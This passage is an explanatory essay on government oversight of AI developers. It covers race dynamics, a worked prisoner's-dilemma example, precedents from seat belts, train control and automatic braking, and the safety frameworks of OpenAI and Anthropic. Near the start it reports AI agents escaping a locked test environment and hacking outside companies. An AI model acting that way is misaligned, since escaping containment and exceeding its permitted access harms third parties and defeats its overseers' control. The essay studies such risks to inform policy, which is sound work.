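# Government oversight of AI research organisations, and why safety methods may need the force of law

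## Why a safety method that works may go unused

Public bodies (government departments, regulators, court officers and intergovernmental organisations) oversee AI research organisations by monitoring, directing or restraining them. Most of the debate about this oversight concerns frontier developers, the few organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, both began with the stated aim of making AI safe and useful to everyone. Both now compete hard for customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

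A safety method is a technical measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, monitoring it in use, or training it differently from the start. The risks range from a chatbot that gives bad legal advice to a system that escapes its developer's control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

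A working safety method helps only if developers use it, and a developer racing against competitors may have good commercial reasons not to. Many researchers therefore want safety methods to have legal backing, meaning a duty, set by law or binding agreement, that a public authority can enforce. Developers mostly offer voluntary commitments instead, which are public promises that no authority can enforce as such.

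### Who pays and who benefits

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the argument at length in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. They start with what a developer gives up by being careful. It spends money on better data, on testing and on studying how people might misuse the system. It may have to accept worse performance, as with a self-driving car that keeps below a set speed, or drop a profitable product. It also loses time, which matters most if the first company to market keeps its customers because switching is a nuisance, and gets scarce chips and researchers before its rivals.

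Askell and colleagues admit that they are assuming developers gain an advantage by being first. Latecomers can copy a pioneer's research and avoid its mistakes, and they often do better. Where they do, developers have much less reason to hurry.

Meanwhile, the benefits of a company's care go largely to other people. If an AI system fails while it is running part of a power grid, most of the victims will not be customers of the company that made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, gives the example of AI tools that make fake intimate images, which harm the people in the pictures rather than the developer. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

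Rivalry adds to the problem. If one company trims its safety work to move faster, it raises its own chance of finishing first and lowers everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim too.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who now runs a nonprofit safety laboratory, has made this case to governments for several years. In 2024 he told a Montreal conference that a lack of government guardrails is "going to favour the people with less ethics" (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). At the 2026 Copenhagen Summit he said "there's a good chance that it's going to be more expensive" to have stronger guardrails, and that government would have to supply the incentive (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI regulation*). He added that even companies with well-meaning leaders must match their rivals or disappear (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*).

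Companies may not adopt a safety method voluntarily, even if it costs no more to run than their current one. Bengio told 80000_Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that his preferred way of training AI need not cost more and might even produce more capable systems. But he said the leading companies put all their attention into small improvements to current training methods because they are fighting for short-term survival. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described the risk of switching: a company that moves a fifth of its staff to an unproven approach falls behind its main competitor if the approach fails.

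### A worked example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and that a safety method costs each of them $30 million. If only one skips it, that developer gets to market sooner and takes $70 million of business from the other. Each developer that skips the method also creates an expected harm of $200 million, which is the cost of a possible accident multiplied by its probability. A and B each bear $20 million of that harm, because an accident at either one scares customers away from both. The public bears the other $160 million.

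The numbers are only illustrative. Measured against the case where both use the method, the outcomes are:

| | Developer A | Developer B | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A skips, B uses it | +80 | −90 | −160 |
| A uses it, B skips | −90 | +80 | −160 |
| Both skip | −10 | −10 | −320 |

A does 80 better by skipping the method, whatever B does. If B uses it, A gets 80 by skipping instead of 0, and if B skips it, A gets −10 instead of −90. B faces the same choice, so both skip, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had used the method. This is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory. Promising each other to use the method does little to change this, because each side still gains 80 by breaking its promise.

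A penalty can change it. The gain from skipping is 100, made up of the 30 saved and the 70 of business won or kept. Against that, the developer counts the 20 of harm that it would itself avoid by complying. It therefore complies when

*chance of being caught × penalty > gain from skipping − own share of the harm avoided*

To deter a developer from skipping the safety method, the expected penalty has to exceed 80. If the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 320, more than three times the gain. A fine of 100, equal to the gain, costs the developer only 25 on average, so skipping the method is still worth 55.

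Better detection can replace heavier fines. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, a fine above 160 is enough to deter them. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 800, which a company worth 500 cannot pay. The authority then needs more inspectors or a different penalty, such as barring the model from sale.

Courts could also change the developer's incentives by making it bear more of the harm. If victims could sue and reliably recover more than half of the public's 160, the developer's share would pass 100 and it would comply without a fine. But as Askell and colleagues point out, a company cannot lose more than it has. If the expected harm of 200 comes from a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster costing 20,000, a company worth 2,000 can lose at most 2,000. Its expected loss is then 20, the same as its share before anyone sued. Liability is therefore weakest against rare and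 enormous accidents, which worry safety researchers most.

### The race as theory and as experiment

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar race between any number of teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, then in equilibrium each of *n* teams chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If enmity falls by half, two teams take every precaution. Knowing every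 team's capability increases the danger. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams that can see each other's capabilities run a risk of two in three. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, because a weak and reckless team is then unlikely to win. These results are theoretical. The model omits customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes that skimping on safety is dangerous.

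A newer model gives reason to doubt that a safety mandate would be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to this research, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If one laboratory holds back alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the benefit is lost.

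So far this supports the adoption argument, but Gan also tries a rule that makes every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, and leaves them free to race. The risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%, so in this model a law that requires safety work but ignores speed leaves most of the danger in place. The 75% starting point is a judgment borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are not estimates of the real risk, and how the policies rank is more interesting than the exact levels.

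In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted beforehand that a higher ceiling would make players more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Further analysis showed that players tended to choose Unsafe when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

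Those later findings are exploratory, and they come from players in a game rather than companies with legal departments. Still, they cast some doubt on the compliance condition above, which assumes that a developer weighs its own losses calmly. If fear of the rival drives the decision, a penalty that looks sufficient on paper may be too small, and a rule that visibly binds the rival might be more effective.

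Staff at the laboratories describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone and that the laboratories want rules that bind everyone at once.

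Such statements are easy to make, though. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can sincerely want regulation in general and still oppose each specific proposal.

### The case for leaving it to the market

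Most products are reasonably safe, partly because companies fear regulators. Customers also avoid dangerous goods, insurers charge careless firms more, victims sue, and a bad accident can ruin a company's reputation. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island" because of the backlash, and suggested they could form a jointly owned insurance company and use it to police each other.

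Competition can increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run a customer chatbot. The agencies bear the financial cost when the chatbot misbehaves, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still spend too little, because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates. The paper deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, so its findings cover harms such as bad legal advice and toxic language, but not loss of control.

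*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead companies to hold back as well as rush, because waiting lets them learn from the mistakes of whoever goes first.

These forces may be weaker for frontier AI. Customers can punish a company only for flaws they can see, and they cannot easily judge the safety of a system that its own makers do not fully understand. The courts may not help much either. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the developer, the companies that build on the model and the people who use it. Drug makers compete fiercely and seldom race to the bottom on safety, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules and heavy liability as well as to reputation and insurance.

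A simpler objection is that a cheap method needs no mandate. Suppose the method in the example cost 5, and skipping it won a developer only 10 of business. The gain from skipping would be 15, less than the 20 of harm to itself that the developer would avoid by using the method, so both developers would use it without any law. Research that makes safety cheaper can therefore get a method adopted as enforcement would, with less dispute. For any particular method, it is reasonable to ask whether money would do more good spent on research or on enforcement.

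A law could also fix the wrong method in place. Several governments decide which models need extra care by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by giving them more computing power while they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that this may undermine such thresholds. A law that named one testing technique could become outdated just as quickly. Askell and colleagues accept that bad regulation can discourage innovation and even increase the risk to the public. This is a strong argument against writing a technique into a statute, but a weaker one against a law that sets a required result and lets an agency update the methods for achieving it.

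Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, objects on different grounds. *Regulating AI Development* argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home but have little control over its development worldwide. Inspectors can find a uranium plant, but from outside, a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. A company that dislikes its supervisor can also move abroad. On this view, a national mandate mainly handicaps the country that passes it. The two-developer example supports this objection, because if only A faces the penalty, A complies and B takes the 70.

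### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who want governments to take charge of AI safety often argue for several things at once:

- Developers will not widely use costly safety methods unless the law makes them.
- Even if every responsible developer used such methods, the law would still have to stop people who deliberately build or use dangerous systems.
- Public bodies should share in governing the laboratory itself, for instance by helping to choose its directors or by approving its major decisions.

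The compliance condition describes the adoption claim, which is that AI research organisations may leave a safety method unused even if it works. This claim depends on the method's cost, and it does not hold for a method that is cheap enough.

The misuse argument applies even if a safety method costs nothing. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantee he hopes for would cover harm that an AI does of its own accord, but would not stop bad people from using the AI for bad ends. Someone could remove the guardrail. In another interview, which CEOInterviews transcribed, he said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that found security flaws in widely used software, had shown that people could turn AI into a weapon. He said this weakened the case for letting companies regulate themselves.

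The 2023 essay *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* makes an extreme form of the misuse claim. It argues that safe AI systems protect nobody if a single careless group can later build an unsafe one, so regulation would remain necessary even after researchers had solved the technical problem. One reply countered that a safe system with a long head start in wealth and technology could hold off any latecomer. The disagreement is about whether attack or defence has the advantage, not about what a safety method costs. The essay's argument also calls for a different kind of law, one that covers hobbyists, criminals and foreign states as well as a few large companies.

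The governance claim does not follow from the other two. A government can require brakes on every car without a seat on the car maker's board. Two further arguments might justify a seat. One is that outsiders may be unable to specify in advance what safety will require, so someone with a public duty needs to be present when decisions are made. The other is Bengio's fear that a small group could use a perfectly safe AI to build a lasting dictatorship, which he now thinks is more likely than an accidental loss of control. But that worry applies to governments too. Bengio considers single governments, like single companies, too prone to seizing power, and prefers a coalition of countries. Another reply to the 2023 essay warned that any authority strong enough to prevent all dangerous AI development would be strong enough to end democracy.

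### Legal forms, and how far a public body can go

A public body's options depend partly on the kind of organisation it oversees. An ordinary company answers to its shareholders, and its directors may treat safety as a means to profit. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. This duty is a limited safeguard, because in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders with a sizeable stake, and not the public, can sue directors for neglecting it.

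A nonprofit has no shareholders and must use its money for its stated purpose. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf and can take them to court. This makes the nonprofit the only one of these forms with a public supervisor of its mission. Organisations can also combine these forms. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the board of the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business.

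Public involvement itself comes in degrees.

| Rung | What the public body does | What happens if the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and advice | Pays for research, lends computing power, publishes guidance | The developer goes without the money |
| Voluntary testing | Examines models that developers choose to share | Nothing |
| Disclosure | Requires published safety plans and accident reports | Fines or a court order |
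| Inspection | Visits, reads internal records and demands changes | Fines or restrictions on the business |
| Licensing | Forbids an activity unless it has approved it in advance | The developer cannot lawfully go ahead |
| A share in governance | Helps to choose directors or approves major decisions | The decision does not take effect |
| Ownership | Runs the laboratory, or controls it as main shareholder | The public body replaces the management |

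The order is rough, since a laboratory that depends on government grants may have less freedom than a rich company that sees an inspector every month. The steps also need different amounts of expertise, which governments lack. *Bengio says Canada can't go it alone* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Bengio's remedy is to make developers hire independent auditors or insurers to assess their products. This is a form of delegated oversight, in which a regulator lets the industry, or a body the industry pays for, do part of the checking. The worry is regulatory capture, where the overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

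Koonin would stop at inspection. He likes the model of bank examiners, who see confidential records all year and can demand that banks fix problems before a crisis. But he notes that banks accept examiners because they need a charter and deposit insurance. AI developers need nothing comparable from the state.

Official policy in the United States requires even less. A presidential order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that nothing in it allows mandatory licensing. That summer, however, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan described the process as having few rules and little transparency. A developer that cannot release a model until officials are satisfied is close to needing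 a licence, but no statute sets out how to get one.

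## Seat belts, train control and automatic braking before and after the law

Laws on AI safety are too new to show whether companies would have adopted the same methods without them, but transport has a longer record. Seat belts came into general use in the United States only after governments made them compulsory. Congress ordered the railroads to install positive train control, which slows or stops a train when its crew is running it unsafely, and they have since finished doing so. Automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent, instead reached nearly all new cars through a voluntary agreement, years before the law required it.

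### Belts that few people bought

The carmaker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later it found that customers had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan (1979) reports in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, that by the mid-1950s researchers had reasonable evidence that belts worked. A Cornell University project collected detailed crash reports from police and doctors, and found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, although many motorists believed it would save them. Ford compared 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched by type of car and crash, and found about 60% less injury with belts.

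Ford then offered belts as an option on its 1956 models and advertised them heavily. Buyers ordered them on 11.2% of those cars. Across the industry, probably 5% to 7% of buyers ordered belts. A pair for the front seat cost about $30 with fitting. Many people feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, and they had no easy way to tell a good belt from a bad one. When the testing organisation Consumers Union tried 39 brands, two-thirds failed, including belts that carmakers sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

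General Motors, which had about half the market, opposed seat belts. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in a report that it would be unethical to recommend belts until they were proven to help. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the industry never published it. But the trade association that General Motors dominated helped stop an early attempt to set a common standard for belts.

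Ford dropped the campaign within months, and carmakers concluded that safety does not sell. Ronan disagrees, because Ford's sales fell 25.5% in 1956 while the whole industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Demand for belts also exceeded supply, because Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from manufacturers used to supplying about 50 a month. This is a fair defence of the campaign, though one buyer in nine is still far from general adoption. Ronan's estimate that the following ten-year delay caused 200,000 deaths is harder to accept. It is ten times the 20,000 lives a year that Ford believed belts could save, which assumes that nearly everyone would have worn them.

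### One law for carmakers and another for drivers

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and a regulation requiring seat belts followed in 1967, according to LSU Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001). New cars now had belts, but only 11% to 14% of Americans wore them in the early 1970s, according to Marist Poll.

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, tracked the risk of death in the average vehicle after removing the effects of roads, drivers and medicine. On an index that starts at 100 in 1955, the risk was still above 90 in 1975. From 1984 it fell steadily, reaching 44 in 2012. The only abrupt improvement in the period came between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws requiring people to wear seat belts led millions to use belts that had been in their cars for years. By 2012, 86% of people wore them.

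Kahane's study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, works back from records of real deaths to estimate how many lives safety technologies saved. If 1,000 drivers were killed in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, steering columns that collapse on impact would have cut the deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Seat belts would have cut the remaining deaths by 42%, to 510, and airbags would have cut those by 25.3%, to 381. Similar calculations for every vehicle and type of crash give an estimated 613,501 lives saved by all vehicle safety technologies between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of these, according to the official breakdown in Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

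That figure measures the effect of belts rather than of the law, because it includes people who would have bought and worn one anyway. The jump after 1984 is better evidence for legal backing, since belts were already available and the law was the main change. It is weaker evidence about a race between companies, because a driver who ignores the belt bears most of the risk personally, while a careless AI developer imposes much of it on other people.

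General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors had the collapsible steering column in all their North American cars for the 1967 model year, before the federal standard took effect in January 1968. They may have been responding to the coming rule, and the government had also set a similar standard for the cars it bought. The 1968 standard did not cover light trucks until September 1981, and some manufacturers waited until then to add the column to theirs. The delay was partly technical, because some large vans had nearly vertical columns that could not easily pass the test.

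### The car that would not start

Before states required seat belt use, NHTSA required an ignition interlock on 1974 models, starting in August 1973. It kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes the interlock as an interim measure, adopted because airbags and other automatic protection were delayed.

The interlock did raise belt use. But carmakers had only about six months' notice, and The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* lists the results: seat sensors could mistake groceries for a passenger, an emergency bypass button sometimes failed, and drivers unplugged the system. *Screw Nader* (Bobit, 1973), an editorial for managers of company cars, reported the largest group of complaints since carmakers dropped the front vent window. The title refers to Ralph Nader,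 the best-known campaigner for car safety.

In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks and let owners remove the ones they had. Thirty years later the law still prevented the agency from requiring the kind of belt reminders it wanted, as the National Academies noted. American belt use was then 75%, compared with 90% to 95% in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries. NHTSA completed a rule on rear-seat warnings in early 2025 and has since eased the timetable for its belt reminder rules at the industry's request, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

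### Twelve years to stop a train

In 2008 a commuter train crash at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, killed 25 people. Congress made positive train control compulsory the same year. The system is meant to prevent collisions between trains and derailments caused by excessive speed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has said that the system could have prevented numerous fatal crashes, Claims Journal (2020) reports.

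The first deadline for positive train control was the end of 2015. The railroads said they needed longer, and Congress moved the final date to the end of 2020, according to Transport Topics. The last two years of the extension were conditional, but almost every railroad got them, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. The Federal Railroad Administration told the Senate in *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) that the system covered 87% of the required track by June 2019. It covered all 57,536 miles by 29 December 2020, two days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced.

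Some of the delay came from having to make different railroads' equipment compatible. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* counts 41 railroads under the law, including seven large freight companies, Amtrak and 28 commuter lines. Their trains run on one another's track, so the equipment on a locomotive has to work with equipment that another company has installed beside the line. A railroad that acted alone would have got only part of the benefit. The law gave the railroads a common system and deadline, and a reason to spend the money.

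The extensions also show a weakness in the compliance condition from the previous section. A penalty deters only if the authorities are willing to use it. Shutting down an industry that carries the country's freight and commuters is hardly a credible threat when most of that industry is going to miss the deadline. A government might be in the same position if several AI developers it relied on were going to miss theirs.

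### A promise that carmakers kept

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on virtually all their cars and lighter trucks by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, negotiated the agreement with NHTSA. They expected it to make the braking standard three years sooner than a regulation would (IIHS, 2016).

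The promise required each car to warn its driver of a coming collision and then brake by itself. In tests at 12 and 25 mph, the car had to slow by at least 10 mph in one or at least 5 mph in both. Companies reported their progress every year in a public file, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped monitor them.

Four companies reached the target three years early, according to an update from NHTSA. Safe Home Alabama's *10 Automakers Fulfill Automatic Emergency Braking Pledge Ahead of Schedule* reported that ten had done so by August 2020, but that five of the 20 were equipping fewer than half of their vehicles. Stellantis, the group that includes Chrysler, went from 43% of its vehicles in 2021 to more than 95% in 2022, and the total reached 15 companies, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors went from 73% to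 98% in the final year. All 20 had met the target by the end of August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). This is a counter-example to the adoption argument, because competing companies put a costly device in nearly every car without a law requiring it.

The record on heavier pickups and vans, those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, is less impressive. These figures combine the 2023 report with IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*:

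| Company | Heavier vehicles with braking, 2019–20 | Heavier vehicles with braking, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | 100% |
| Nissan | 9% | 100% |
| Ford | 62% | 78% |
| Stellantis (Fiat Chrysler in 2020) | 11% | 47% |
| General Motors | 0% | 6% |

The 2016 announcement promised automatic braking on virtually all heavier vehicles by September 2025. In 2023, however, IIHS described the target as 95% of a company's total production, lighter and heavier vehicles combined. General Motors already met that target with automatic braking on 6% of its heavier vehicles, because it sold so many lighter ones. A regulator could set an equally loose target, but it would normally have to publish a draft and answer objections first.

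### The rule that followed

Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued one in 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* gives the agency's reasons for going beyond automakers' voluntary commitment. About 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of automatic braking, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, the top speed in the voluntary tests. The agency was also unsure that market pressure would work as well for pedestrian protection, because the people protected are not the ones buying the car. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

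The rule requires much more than carmakers had promised. A car must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark, and start braking at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is likely. Carmakers objected that this would make cars more expensive and annoy drivers without much benefit, and their trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

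On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency had called the technology mature enough to mandate in 2024, but now said that progress had been slower than expected and that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The public has 60 days to comment once the official register publishes the proposal. Safety campaigners called the delay unnecessary (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The head of IIHS had already said in 2024 that the original date gave carmakers longer than they needed (Carrier Management, 2024).

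If the proposal is adopted, the law will take full effect eight years after the voluntary agreement achieved its results. The agreement brought in automatic braking much faster, but in a much weaker form.

### Why this promise held

Cost alone does not explain much. Seat belts cost Ford about $5 each in 1956, or $25 for a car with five, yet they remained optional. The 2016 agreement was helped by its modest target, a level of braking that cars on the road had already achieved. When the government asked for more, the same industry went to court.

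Buyers could also see the result in safety ratings. NHTSA was adding automatic braking to its five-star ratings, which carmakers covet, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). IIHS and *Consumer Reports* also gave credit for it. Train passengers have no such guide to the equipment on the line. Ratings have limits, though. NHTSA found that while it relied on them to promote electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, only about 70% of vehicles had it. The figure for rear visibility systems was about the same. This suggests the braking agreement had an effect beyond that of ratings, probably because each company had committed to a number and a date.

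Anyone can count the cars that have a device, and a track test can show whether it works, although the companies vouched for their own systems. In 1956, people buying seat belts had no standard for the belts and no count of how many cars had them.

Having only 20 companies to bring together probably helped. But three companies had about 95% of the American market in 1956, and the largest of them used its position to oppose seat belts. Having few firms makes agreement easier, whether they are adopting a safety measure or resisting one.

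NHTSA also helped to write the 2016 braking agreement and said it would continue working on regulation, with 2025 as the earliest realistic date for a rule. A company that broke its promise could expect to face a legal duty soon afterwards. In 1956 the threat of regulation was much more distant. Robert McNamara, who ran Ford's safety campaign, warned colleagues that the government would step in if carmakers did nothing, and it did so ten years later. All these conditions were present in the braking agreement, so this one case cannot show which mattered most. A voluntary commitment on AI that lacked most of them would be unlikely to succeed in the same way.

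### Requiring a device that nobody has proved

The comparison with AI fails when it comes to evidence. Carmakers and regulators knew that seat belts and low-speed braking worked before they became universal. IIHS found that automatic braking with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes, which it could measure because such crashes are so common. The disasters that most worry AI researchers are rare or have never happened, so nobody can compare the accident records of developers that use a safety method with those of developers that do not.

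Kahane reports that the effectiveness of seat belts stayed quite stable as cars changed. There is less reason to expect this of AI safety methods, because a test or monitoring system that works on one model may fail on a more capable one a few months later.

Transport rules have sometimes required technology too early. Seat belts were proven in 1973, but the ignition interlock was not, and its faults helped turn the public against it. The requirement for automatic braking at high speed and in the dark may also be premature, if NHTSA's latest account of the technology is right. Waiting has sometimes been wise. In the mid-1980s carmakers tried windshields made of glass and plastic, which they expected to prevent even more facial cuts than ordinary safety glass, but they gave them up after a few models. A law based on those expectations would have put them in every car.

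Train control is the best argument for requiring a safety method by law before it is finished, since railroads were still fixing the software eleven years after Congress required it. The mandate eventually worked because everyone agreed on what the system had to do and inspectors could certify that it did so. For many AI safety methods, researchers have not yet agreed on a test that a method would have to pass.

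Legislators can require AI research organisations to report accidents and test results before anyone knows which safety methods work, and those reports would help show which ones do. The case for seat belts rested on accident reports that police and doctors filled in years before any federal rule.

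## AI companies' safety promises and the laws that followed

Frontier AI developers wrote their own safety rules before any law required them to. These safety frameworks set out how a developer will test its models and when it will consider one too dangerous to train further or release. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have since made such frameworks compulsory, though the companies still write most of their content.

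### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more joined later. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, each company promised to publish a safety framework that states which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that went beyond those limits.

No authority could enforce these commitments. Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but told reporters that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had already agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's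 *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, but it is hard to tell whether these commit the companies to anything. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title by sorting the framework's statements according to whether they demand, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action, and comparing them with a catalogue of AI risks. This is a demanding test, since few company policies that leave the final decision to management would pass it. But OpenAI's framework does leave that decision to management, which can reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group.

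The Seoul promise not to develop a model beyond the limits has fared worse than the promise to publish. Within two years, OpenAI and Anthropic had made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors did.

### Frameworks that depend on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level opens a new route, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development,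 and says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

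These conditions have some value, particularly the public announcement, but the one about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one may add little to the total risk, so a developer could cut its safeguards substantially and still meet the condition. If every developer had the same clause, each would only need to be slightly more careful than the least careful one.

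Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

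Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because of competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of the problem.

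Two of Anthropic's other reasons had less to do with competitors. First, it had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, some of the safeguards might have been impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A law could not create a safeguard like this, but it could require every developer to wait until one existed.

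What Anthropic still promises about delay depends on the state of the race:

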